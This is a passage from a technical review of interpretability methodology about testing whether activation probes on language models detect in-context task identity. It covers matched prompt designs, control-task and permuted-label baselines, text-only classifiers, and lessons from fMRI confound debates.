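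This criterion requires knowing which edits preserve the task, and Eisenstein argues that no useful definition of spuriousness can avoid this kind of domain knowledge. In the English-to-French example, replacing the French answers with German ones changes the task, so the language of the answers counts as part of the task. Yet a probe could detect French without any information about how the outputs relate to the inputs. In the crossed table above, both relations occur with French answers, so a probe could not tell them apart just by detecting French.

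Eisenstein's criterion is more useful for designing prompts, because researchers can turn each disagreement about a feature into an edit and test it. Gardner and colleagues' rule works better as a minimum standard, because a set of prompts that fails it still contains words that reveal the task.

Activations can also represent a task's identity without representing the text statistic that defines it, at least in small models. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one (*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*). Each chain had ten states, and the task was to continue a sequence from one of $K$ chains fixed before training. These tasks differ only in how often each state follows each other state, so the defining statistic is a count of neighbouring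 pairs.

With few chains, the networks learned to recognise which chain they were seeing. They turned each pair of neighbouring states into a vector and averaged these vectors over the sequence. Later parts of the network combined this average with the current state to predict the next one. When Gibson and colleagues took the average from a sequence of chain B and inserted it into a run on chain A, the network predicted as if it were in chain B. Linear decoding indicated that the average represents the probability of each chain given the sequence and doesn't directly encode the pair counts.

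With more than about 94 chains, the networks instead based their predictions on what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which also worked for chains that were not in the training data. This method needs the pair statistics but not the chain's identity. The same behaviour can thus rest on task identity or on a running statistic, and a researcher can build decoders for both and compare them. It is unknown which is closer to what a large language model does with a list task.

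### Fourteen tasks in Gemma 3 and Qwen3

The study by Li and colleagues, described earlier, shows how much matching matters. They worked with Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main analyses on Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion. Most tasks had 512 question-and-answer pairs, and every prompt used the same layout, with the question marked Q and the answer marked A, so format was matched from the start. Across the 14 tasks, each probe had 1,050 activations for training and 350 for testing.

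The 14 tasks are far from matched in vocabulary. Four (antonyms, capitals, French translations and naming the company behind a product) each use their own words. Three use lists of colours and animals, and ask for the colour, the number of colours or the colour's position. Three more ask the same or nearly the same questions about fruit. One asks for a word's length and has digits as answers. Only the last three, which ask for the first, middle or last of five words, use the same vocabulary in both their inputs and their outputs.

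A rule that looked only at vocabulary would identify 11 tasks and guess among the other three:

$$\frac{11 + 3 \times \tfrac13}{14} \approx 86\%$$

Vocabulary could therefore account for most of the probes' near-perfect score at the shared format tokens, but only up to 86%. To score higher, the probes must also have separated the first-, middle- and last-word tasks to a considerable extent, which vocabulary can't explain.

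Another of Li and colleagues' results gives some support to their caveat about vocabulary. The task vector for a simple task can differ depending on whether the task appears alone or as the first step of a longer one, even though both vectors make the model produce the same answer. They suggest that vocabulary differences may be one reason.

The shared-vocabulary subset on which accuracy stayed high consists of nine list tasks, so chance is 11%. Li and colleagues plot the accuracies by layer and position but give no figures for them. This subset excludes the simplest explanations, since no task has its own countries, French words or digits. It doesn't match length, however:

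| Tasks | Words in the list | Words in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First; middle; last | 5 | 1 |
| First and last | 3 | 2 |
| Reverse; shift | 3 | 3 |
| First, middle and last | 5 | 3 |
| Reverse; shift | 5 | 5 |

The nine tasks fall into five groups by length. A rule that used only the two lengths and picked at random within each group would be right 5 times out of 9 (56%), five times chance. Accuracy within the groups would be much more informative, particularly for the first-, middle- and last-word tasks and for the two pairs of reverse and shift (shifting a list moves its first word to the end). A high score there would rule out both vocabulary and length as explanations. Distance could still explain it, because the answer word is one, three or five list words back, depending on which position the task requires.

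In an additional experiment on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the format tokens other than the colon before the answer, then tested them at that colon on different prompts. Accuracy was 74.5% for the list tasks, where chance was about 6%, and 100% for the other tasks. Leaving the colon after Q out of the training data raised accuracy on the list tasks to 80.7%. The list tasks were harder to decode, as one would expect if vocabulary had been making the others easy, but they might also be harder because their representations vary more from one token to the next.

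The same study compares decoding with transfer, meaning whether an activation can make the model do the task. For each model and task, Li and colleagues used 50 queries to find the layer where task vectors from 8-shot prompts worked best, then took vectors at that layer from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations. In the Gemma models, vectors from longer prompts restored 12 of the 14 tasks better, all except the two counting tasks.

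Transfer mostly failed at the other format tokens, even though the best layer was chosen separately for each one. Because probes could still identify the task at those tokens, Li and colleagues conclude that a model has an "inert" sensitivity to the task throughout the prompt, but only forms a usable representation of it just before answering.

This is plausible, but surface features predict much of the same pattern. A probe could identify the capital task from a line break whose activation reflects only that the prompt is full of countries, even if the model couldn't use that activation to do the task. Failed transfer doesn't prove that an activation lacks usable task information, though. In the Qwen3 models, vectors for choosing the first of five words recovered less than half of the 32-shot accuracy even when they came from the colon before the answer, where transfer normally works best.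 And activations from the colon after Q helped restore some tasks when Li and colleagues moved them to the final colon, which suggests that this earlier token has some usable task information.

The two kinds of representation also overlap less for list tasks. Li and colleagues found the 20 directions along which the transferable activations vary most and measured how much of each classifier's direction lies within them. The share was 40–60% for most of the simpler tasks but only 10–25% for the others, mainly list operations. When the classifiers could use only those 20 directions, their accuracy fell to 34.8% on list tasks but stayed almost perfect on the others. This may be because differences in vocabulary account for much of the main variation, which would help a classifier on exactly the tasks where vocabulary differs.

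### New words in every prompt

Sharing a pool of words balances how often each word occurs in each task, but the words keep their ordinary meanings and associations. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, avoid this by making up a small language for every prompt. A prompt of this kind looks like this:

```
small tem = tem-ka
big drosh = drosh-lin
one prav = prav-esh
many kolt = kolt-dor
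small one huf = huf-ka-esh
small many yub = yub-ka-dor
big one snerl = snerl-lin-esh
big many trib =
```

The correct answer is "trib-lin-dor", which combines the ending for "big" with the ending for "many". A model that copied from the most similar example, "big one", would write "trib-lin-esh".

The generator builds each invented word from 36 beginnings, 9 vowels and 22 final parts, which allows 7,128 combinations. For each prompt, it draws four endings from a set of 30, assigns their meanings afresh and shuffles the lines. The ending "-ka" might mean "small" in one prompt and "many" in the next. No fixed association between words and endings can solve the task, and the model can't have learned this particular language in training.

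Yang and colleagues created the design to separate copying from combining. They compared the probabilities of the correct and copied answers in 17 models. In six, the copied answer received at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, and in eight it received at most 30%. Model size alone didn't explain the difference, since the copied answer was mostly more probable in Pythia-12B, while the correct answer was more probable in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

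They also used a matched control. When they deleted the two lines of the closest example, the log-probability of the correct answer rose by 3.30 relative to the copied answer in Pythia-2.8B. Deleting two unrelated lines of the same length changed it by only 0.05, so shortening the prompt didn't cause the effect.

Yang and colleagues did not train a probe for task identity, but their design would suit one. One of their control versions reverses the order of the two endings, so that "small one huf" becomes "huf-esh-ka". A researcher could treat the two orders as two tasks and write each prompt both ways. The paired prompts would contain the same invented words and endings, equally often, in lines of the same length. Because the endings change meaning from prompt to prompt, a probe could not identify the task from whether "-ka" comes first. It would need information about how the order of the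 endings relates to the order of "small" and "one". This design matches more than the nine list tasks do because it fixes length as well as vocabulary.

Invented words create problems with tokenization. All 30 endings are separate tokens after a hyphen in Pythia and Gemma, but the Qwen tokenizer merges some hyphens with the ending that follows, and an ending can take several tokens. In a version of the test based on Southern Quechua nouns, most of the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models tested ranked the correct form first on at least 83% of prompts when each suffix had its own token. In standard spelling, where the tokenizer often merges the end of the noun with the suffix, eight models ranked it first on only 1–10%. Prompts that look matched as text may therefore be badly matched once a particular model tokenizes them.

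A strict design can also make the task too hard. The Pythia models wrote the correct form on at most 5% of prompts, versus 93% for Qwen3-8B. If a probe failed on Pythia's activations, it would be unclear whether the activations did not encode the task or the model had never inferred it. It therefore makes sense to measure the model's accuracy on the matched prompts before training any probe.

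## Baselines: control tasks, shuffled labels and text-only classifiers

Even with well-matched prompts, chance is the weakest baseline for a probe's accuracy. A probe can beat chance by memorising items that recur in the test set, by picking up word counts or, on a small test set, by luck. Ruling out each of these explanations requires its own baseline.

### Random labels that a probe can learn

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) set out to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe reads the activation at a word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or plural noun. The control task uses the same words and tags, but assigns each distinct word a tag at random. If "dog" is assigned a verb tag, it keeps that tag everywhere in the training and test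 sentences. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Its best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks that can also pick up nonlinear patterns. These are their results on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model:

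| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probes gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones, so their small advantage may be due to memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of their capacity to memorise, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular way to constrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help.

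Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that extracts information and one that learns the task itself. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information $I(T;R)$, which is how much the activation $R$ reveals about the label $T$. A probe's prediction loss gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however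 complex, and have no reason to penalise memorisation.

In place of control tasks they propose control functions. A control function $c$ removes some of the information in the activation, and the researcher measures how much the probe loses:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

One of their control functions replaces a word's activation with a fixed vector for that word, which discards the rest of the sentence. The activations of multilingual BERT (a 2018 language model) contained more information about parts of speech than the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9%.

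Their argument also applies to task identity. Any information a probe finds at the final arrow was already in the prompt, and the model can only change how easy it is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction is the more useful thing to study, but they don't offer a measure of it.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction. They write the loss of a probe $q$ as

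$$H(p, q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of labels given activations and the last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from it. The loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe fits $p$ closely, so the two cases do differ. They also derive nearly identical error terms for control tasks and control functions, and conclude that the two methods are equivalent.

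Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments support this less well. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They count this as strong agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlate about as weakly, but a simpler reading is that all of these criteria are noisy.

The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's control task they aren't, because the label depends on the word and the activation encodes the word. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) show how much this matters in *Probing via Prompting*. They froze GPT-2 and trained a prefix of 200 virtual tokens, placed before the input, so that the model's own next-token prediction gave the tag without a separate classifier. This probe reached 94.28% on real tags and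 74.48% on random ones, for a selectivity of 19.8, the lowest of the three probes they compared.

They then repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Accuracy on the random tags fell to 7.66%, about the same as always guessing one tag. A linear probe's accuracy also fell, from 48.75% to 35.76%. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, randomising the model would have made no difference, so control accuracy must also depend on how accessible word identity is in the activations. Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on the same activations, but comparisons between layers, such as the one for ELMo, are harder to interpret.

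### Random labels for task identity

In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Few-shot prompts present the same difficulty, because a control task needs something that recurs across prompts and can be assigned a random label.

The query is one option. A researcher can give each query word a random task name and keep that name wherever the query occurs. With four tasks, and with 80% of test queries also present in training, a probe that memorised perfectly would score

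$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 85\%$$

If the training and test sets share no queries, every probe, however large, will score about 25% on this control. The control then adds nothing, because the probe can't memorise held-out queries. In a matched design, where each query appears equally often in every task, memorising queries can't improve accuracy on the real labels either.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) ran shuffled-label controls on 12 in-context tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes predicted the answer word rather than the task, and a prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the probe's ten highest-scoring words. When the task was to name an object's category, the probe on base Gemma 2 scored 93% and its control 20%. For naming an object's colour, the probes scored 82–88% across the six models, but the controls scored 88–99%.

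Without the control, the colour result would have looked like a success in all six models. Nadaf concludes that none of the decoders tried could recover a link between the object and its colour. This conclusion is too strong. The task has only about eight colours and the probe gets ten guesses, so it can list every colour and be right whatever the object is. This measure could hardly have detected the link. Scoring only the first guess would be a better test.

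A probe that relies on a confound can easily pass a random-label control. Suppose half the prompts are about capitals and half about antonyms, and the probe detects only whether a prompt contains country names. It scores 100% on the real labels. On the random labels, half the country queries are labeled "capital" and half "antonym", so detecting country names doesn't help and the probe scores 50%. Its selectivity is 50 points, the highest possible with two tasks, though it uses no information about how inputs relate to outputs. The output-word rule that scored 75% on four tasks would score 25% on random labels, so its selectivity would also be 50 points.

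The random labels have no connection to vocabulary, format or length. A probe can raise its control score only by recognising individual items, so selectivity measures only memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, addresses this by requiring both a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that a researcher can build from the surface differences between the two sets of items. The same requirement makes sense in few-shot studies, because their tasks are also sets of prompts with surface differences.

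### Controls aimed at one feature

A control can test for a confound if its labels preserve only the real labels' connection to the suspected feature. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built such a control for position in the text. They recorded the activation at each token while a model reasoned step by step, then inserted each activation into a run where they told the model to answer immediately. They used a linear probe to predict which activations would make the model answer correctly.

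Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by estimating the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to find out how well:

- The origin control gives all activations at one position the same random label. A probe can learn it only by recovering the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, and nothing else about the activation predicts the label.

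Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe scored 0.836, the origin control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. The probe can therefore read position from the activations, but position helps only a little in predicting success, because real success rates vary much less between positions than random labels do. Most of the real probe's performance must come from something other than position. One exception was a set of questions about causation in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the real probe scored 0.524 and beat the within-position control by only 0.042.

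These controls account only for position. If activations at digits worked more often than activations at other tokens, a probe that recognised digits would pass both controls.

The within-position control also works for task identity. To test for label vocabulary in the four-task example, a researcher would shuffle the task names among prompts whose answers are English words, separately in the training and test sets. This mixes the antonym and synonym labels but leaves the capital and French labels unchanged. A probe that uses only the output vocabulary will score 75% on both the shuffled and the real labels, so its lead over the control will be zero. If every task had its own vocabulary, the shuffle would change nothing and no probe could beat the control, which would be the right result because such prompts can't separate the task from its vocabulary.

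### Permuted labels

Permuted labels resemble a control task but are used to measure how well a probe can score by luck on a dataset of a given size. The researcher shuffles the task names across all prompts, retrains and tests the probe, and repeats this many times. No rule connects the training labels to the test labels, so accuracy should average out at chance. The spread around that average shows how far above chance a probe can score by luck.

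*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula for the p-value. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles reach at least the real accuracy, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

Suppose a probe for four tasks gets 34 of 100 test prompts right, and 2 of 100 shuffles do at least as well. Then p = 3/101, or about 0.03. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and just under 0.01 with 100.

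Prompts that share a list or a query are not independent, and a shuffle that ignores this can make the spread look too small. The usual solution is to move related labels together. *Refit the Probe* (2026), where the label changes along each sequence, moved whole label sequences between inputs. The control then scored about 24% on a nested-bracket task, which is what position alone predicts, while the real probe reached 100%.

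Most published probes would pass a permutation test, since their accuracy is usually far above chance, but so would a probe that only detects country names.

### Classifiers that see only the text

The most direct check for surface features is to train a classifier on the prompts, without any activations. The usual version counts words using TF-IDF, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one per vocabulary word. Each number reflects how often the word occurs in the prompt, with less weight for words that are common across prompts. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these numbers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes this procedure and tests four sets of features: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone. It uses the best of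 the four as its baseline.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and a constant guess of the most common label. The study reports the probe's lead over the stronger of these two baselines in percentage points.

In recent comparisons, probes often outperform text-only classifiers by much less than the probes' accuracy would suggest. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) decodes ten emotions from descriptions, with chance at 10%. The best probe scored 63.6%, the shuffled-label baseline scored 10.6%, and a classifier using only word counts scored 54.6%. The word-count classifier therefore reached 83% of the probe's margin over chance, which could not be inferred from the shuffled-label result.

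In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes identified types of reasoning step better overall than a text classifier in all three models, but the text classifier was slightly better at recognising decomposition, where a problem is broken into parts, because such steps use stock phrases. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), where performance with shuffled labels was also close to chance, the probes beat a classifier on the scenario text across most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for sentiment, with an AUROC of 0.97 for a method that uses activations and 0.83 for word counts. Some of this gap probably comes from phrases like "not bad", whose meaning word counts miss.

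These studies decode emotions, reasoning steps and judgements, not in-context tasks. For the 14 tasks in Gemma 3, the earlier 86% figure is a rough estimate of the same baseline, worked out by hand. Training a text classifier would measure that baseline directly.

The strength of a text baseline depends on the classifier and its training data. For toxicity, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.836 for word counts with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. Training the text classifier on less data than the probe will therefore overstate the probe's lead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) avoids this by training its probes and text classifiers on the same 1,600 queries.

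The choice of text classifier matters even more. In the matched first-word and last-word prompts, a classifier based on word counts scores 50%, but a line of code that compares the words on either side of the arrow scores 100%. The text classifier should therefore include every surface rule the researcher can think of. But Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a powerful enough text classifier can always match the probe. *Structured but Silent* also compares its probes with a sentence-embedding model, a neural network trained on language. If such a model can infer the task from the demonstrations, a tie with it would not show that the probe relies on surface features.

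The text classifier may also do well on prompts like those it was trained on and badly on new ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than the activation probe on other datasets. A text classifier and a probe can therefore score the same on prompts from one source but differ on prompts from others.

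### Untrained models and embeddings

A neural network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input. Comparing a trained model with such a network shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this comparison for BERT, using probes that predict whether film reviews are positive from the average activation at each layer. It tested them on 1,000 sentences, against probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat chance by a wide margin, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies.

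For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, since a word's embedding (the vector it starts with before the first layer) already reveals a lot about its part of speech, and some of that survives random layers.

Probing the embeddings directly is a version of this baseline that needs less compute. In *From Encoding to Generation*, it scored 54.5%, almost the same as word counts. It doesn't work at a shared token such as the final arrow, because the embedding there is the same in every prompt. Averaging the embeddings over the whole prompt is more useful, since the average reflects which words the prompt contains. Probing an untrained model is another option at the arrow, because even random attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

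A probe can score better on a trained model than on a randomised one and still rely on a confound. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), which decodes the genre of a text from Mistral-7B, uses a randomised copy of the model as its control and argues that a better score on the real model would mean the probes do not rely on spurious correlations. But a model also learns surface features in training. A trained model gives Lima and Tokyo similar activations because both are cities, but a randomised model has not learned this similarity. A probe that only recognises cities would therefore do better on the trained model, especially when the test cities are new to the probe.

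### A worked example

Suppose a researcher probes the four example tasks at the final arrow, with 100 test prompts per task. All the numbers are invented:

| Measurement | Accuracy (%) | Real probe's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real probe | 92 | |
| Word-count classifier on the prompts | 81 | 11 |
| Control task, random label per query | 40 | 52 |
| Permuted labels, average of 100 shuffles | 25 | 67 |

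If the best of the 100 shuffles reached 30%, the p-value is 1/101, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the 92%. The 67-point lead supports the claim that the activations carry information correlated with the task, whatever that information is.

The control score of 40% is 15 points above chance, so the probe can memorise some queries, but far too few to reach 92%. If the control had scored 90%, the researcher would need to retest with new queries before trusting the result. The 52-point gap between the probe's task score and its control score is not evidence against a surface-feature confound.

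Only the 11-point lead over the text classifier is evidence about surface features, and the overall figures understate it. If both classifiers get all the capital and French prompts right, the probe must score 84% on antonyms and synonyms, and the text classifier 62%. Chance is 50%. The lead on this pair is then 22 points, with a standard error of about 4. This supports the claim that a linear probe can distinguish antonym prompts from synonym prompts using information in the activations that word counts don't capture, which is narrower than the claim that the model represents the task.

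A probe could still be relying on memorised word pairs. If "hot → cold" appears in both training and test prompts, the probe might learn that this pair indicates the antonym task, as a classifier that counts adjacent word pairs can. Researchers can check by retraining both on prompts that contain none of the test pairs and testing them again.

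## Correcting statistically for features that could not be matched

Researchers can't match every feature when they write the prompts. Some features, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, are known only after the model runs. Others, such as token counts, may differ between tasks in an existing dataset. Researchers can instead measure these features and correct for them in the analysis. Brain-imaging researchers have argued for years about how to do this, including in a dispute over whether they had decoded rules or reaction times.

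### Rules or reaction times

In *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) scanned people as they followed rules linking stimuli to responses. (This is not the Todd who led the work on function vectors.) A classifier could identify the rule a person was following from activity in the prefrontal cortex, as other studies had recently reported. A conventional analysis of average activity levels showed no difference between the rules.

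Individual participants reacted faster under one rule than under the other, but the group as a whole did not. When Todd and colleagues controlled for reaction time, the decoding result disappeared. Slower reactions usually mean that a person finds the task harder, and many brain areas become more active when people work harder, so the classifier may have detected effort rather than the rule.

Discover Magazine's *fMRI*, an article about the study, quotes the researchers as limiting their criticism to claims of the form "Brain region A represents information X". The criticism doesn't apply to the claim that activity in a region can predict behaviour, which is true whatever information the classifier uses.

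### Why opposite differences don't cancel

Suppose a brain area becomes more active with effort but contains no information about the rule. One person finds rule A harder by an amount $d$, and another finds rule B harder by the same amount. In the invented numbers below, activity also varies from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| | Activity, rule A | Activity, rule B | Difference | Best accuracy |
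| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 69% |
| Person 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 69% |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |

The differences in activity cancel, so the conventional analysis correctly finds nothing. The accuracies don't cancel. Each person has their own classifier, which learns "high activity means rule A" for the first person and the reverse for the second. If activity is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two rules differ by $\Delta$, the best possible accuracy is

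$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula contains the size of $\Delta$ but not its sign. Accuracy is at or above 50% for everyone, and any difference in either direction raises the group average. Scanning more people makes things worse, because the average stays at 69% while the statistical test becomes more certain that it exceeds chance.

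This undermines counterbalancing, a standard experimental method. Researchers often have half the participants learn rule A first and the other half learn rule B first, so that the effects of practice cancel across the group. These effects cancel when researchers compare average activity, but each participant's classifier can still use them.

The same mistake is possible with language models when a researcher averages probe accuracy over several models or sets of prompts. Suppose the antonym prompts for one model use colons and the synonym prompts use arrows, and the separators are reversed for a second model. Over the whole study, each separator is equally common in each task. But each model has its own probe, and both probes can score 100% by detecting the separator. The separators have to be balanced within the data for each probe.

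### The reply and later tests

Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) replied with their own data in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*. They compared two ways of removing the effect of reaction time, and both showed that reaction time had a negligible influence on how well they could decode rules. They accept that decoding is less specific than the conventional analysis because it is more sensitive, and that researchers have to think harder about what differs between their conditions, but they don't see this as a reason to return to a less sensitive method.

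The two results are compatible, since reaction times may differ between rules in one experiment and hardly at all in another. But the methods also differed. As Snoek and colleagues describe it, Woolgar and colleagues dealt with reaction time while estimating the activity patterns. They modelled the scanner signal $s$ as

$$s = X\beta_x + C\beta_c + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ describes the conditions and $C$ the reaction times, and gave the classifier only the estimates of $\beta_x$. Todd and colleagues also removed reaction time from the signal, but then removed it a second time from the finished estimates for each trial, using the whole dataset at once. Snoek and colleagues found that this second step can push accuracy below its true level, so it might explain why the decoding result vanished. To settle the matter, someone would have to reanalyse the original data with an unbiased correction.

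Two other findings make the original worry reasonable. Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, decoded reaction time from areas across the cortex when they modelled each of 50 people separately. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* (2009) cites a survey of 170 brain-imaging studies, only 9% of which had explicitly modelled reaction time.

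Later studies of task decoding have often tested whether reaction times differ between tasks. In *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* (Wisniewski, Forstmann and Brass, 2019), people chose between two ways of assigning coloured buttons to categories of objects, then held the choice in mind until the objects appeared. A classifier identified the choice from activity in the parietal cortex with 54.6% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Average reaction times were about the same for both assignments, and the data were roughly 100 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one (Bayes factor 0.01).

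That is good evidence that neither assignment was harder for the group as a whole, but it doesn't count against the explanation that Todd and colleagues proposed, because the averages would also match if half the participants were slower with one assignment and half with the other. Wisniewski and colleagues did regress reaction times out of the data before decoding rewards in the same experiment, and this made little difference.

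*Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* (2020) contains a more direct test. People responded faster in some tasks than in others, so the analysis included the difference in reaction time between conditions as an extra predictor of the difference between their activity patterns. Reaction time explained no additional variance in either of the brain networks studied, and one of them, the default mode network, still distinguished the tasks (p = 0.02). Reaction time can therefore explain the decoding of rules in some data and not in others, so researchers have to test for its effect in each study.

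### Running the same analysis on the feature

Before correcting for a feature, a researcher can check whether it could confound the result. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The same analysis approach*, recommend running the exact procedure planned for the real data on other inputs, including the variables of the experimental design, control data and simulated data. For a probe, this includes a text-only baseline that uses the same classifier and splits but takes only a single number as input, such as the prompt's length in tokens.

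Using the same procedure matters because the procedure itself can create problems. Görgen and colleagues warn that traditional design principles can fail when combined with cross-validation, in which a researcher divides the data into folds and tests on each fold after training on the rest. Suppose there are four antonym prompts and four synonym prompts, and in each task two prompts use colons as separators and two use arrows. The separator is balanced across the tasks, so one would expect a classifier that sees only the separator to score 50%.

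Holding out one prompt per task for testing can unbalance the training data. If the held-out antonym prompt has a colon and the held-out synonym prompt has an arrow, the training data contain one antonym prompt with a colon and two with arrows, and the reverse for synonyms. The classifier learns that colons indicate synonyms and gets both test prompts wrong. This happens for half of the possible test pairs. In the other half, the two test prompts have the same separator, so the training data remain balanced and the classifier guesses. Its average accuracy across all pairs is 25%. A correlation test on the full dataset would not detect this problem, but running the same analysis on the separator does. Balancing the separator within every fold fixes it.

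*Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (2025) gives an example of the check. People answered more slowly when judging themselves than when judging someone else, and a classifier distinguished the two conditions with 63.14% accuracy. The researchers then relabelled the same blocks of trials as slow or fast and ran the classifier on those labels. Its accuracy was 51.71%, which was not significantly above chance, so reaction time is unlikely to explain the main result.

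Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022), in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, used the approach to compare corrections. They worried that a person's sex and the site where the study recruited them could explain their predictions. Besides predicting alcohol misuse from the brain, they therefore predicted sex and site from the brain, and misuse from sex and from site. All of these predictions succeeded before any correction. For a probe, the equivalent checks after a correction should come out as follows:

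| Check | After regression | After balancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the feature from the activations | Chance | Can stay high |
| Predict the task from the feature | Unchanged | Chance |

Regression is meant to remove the feature from the activations, while balancing removes the association between the feature and the task. Either is enough to prevent a probe from using the feature to decode the task.

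Giving the probe the prompt's length as an extra input does not correct its accuracy for length. Snoek and colleagues point out that adding a variable controls for it in the coefficients of a regression but not in the accuracy of a classifier. Accuracy is a single number that combines all the inputs, so an extra input that predicts the task can only raise it. Reading the probe's weights doesn't solve this, because an input can have a large weight and no correlation with the task.

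### Balancing by dropping prompts

If synonym prompts tend to be longer than antonym prompts, a researcher can drop long synonym prompts and short antonym prompts until length no longer predicts the task. Snoek and colleagues tested this kind of subsampling while decoding gender from brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, trying to exclude the influence of overall brain size. Brain size correlated with gender at about 0.6, and a classifier given only brain size had an F1 score of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5.

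They dropped people until the correlation between size and gender was no longer significant (p > 0.1), then searched for folds that were balanced too. This removed 46% of the people in one type of scan and 40% in the other. The classifier did better for many of the settings they tried, even though losing data and one source of information should have made it worse.

Simulations showed that accuracy rises because subsampling tends to remove the cases that are hard to classify. In one simulated dataset, accuracy rose from 0.589 to 0.801 after subsampling. The classifier was wrong on 75% of the cases that subsampling had removed and on only 20% of those it had kept. Snoek and colleagues picked this dataset as the most extreme of 1,000, so the size of the effect isn't typical, but they found the same pattern in the brain scans. The higher accuracy is measured on an easier set of cases. Subsampling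 is therefore a form of circular selection, because the full dataset, including the test cases, determines which cases remain.

The stopping rule also has a weakness, because dropping data can make a correlation non-significant even if the feature remains as unbalanced as before. With 117 people, a correlation of 0.15 is non-significant, and with 20 people, one of 0.37 would be too.

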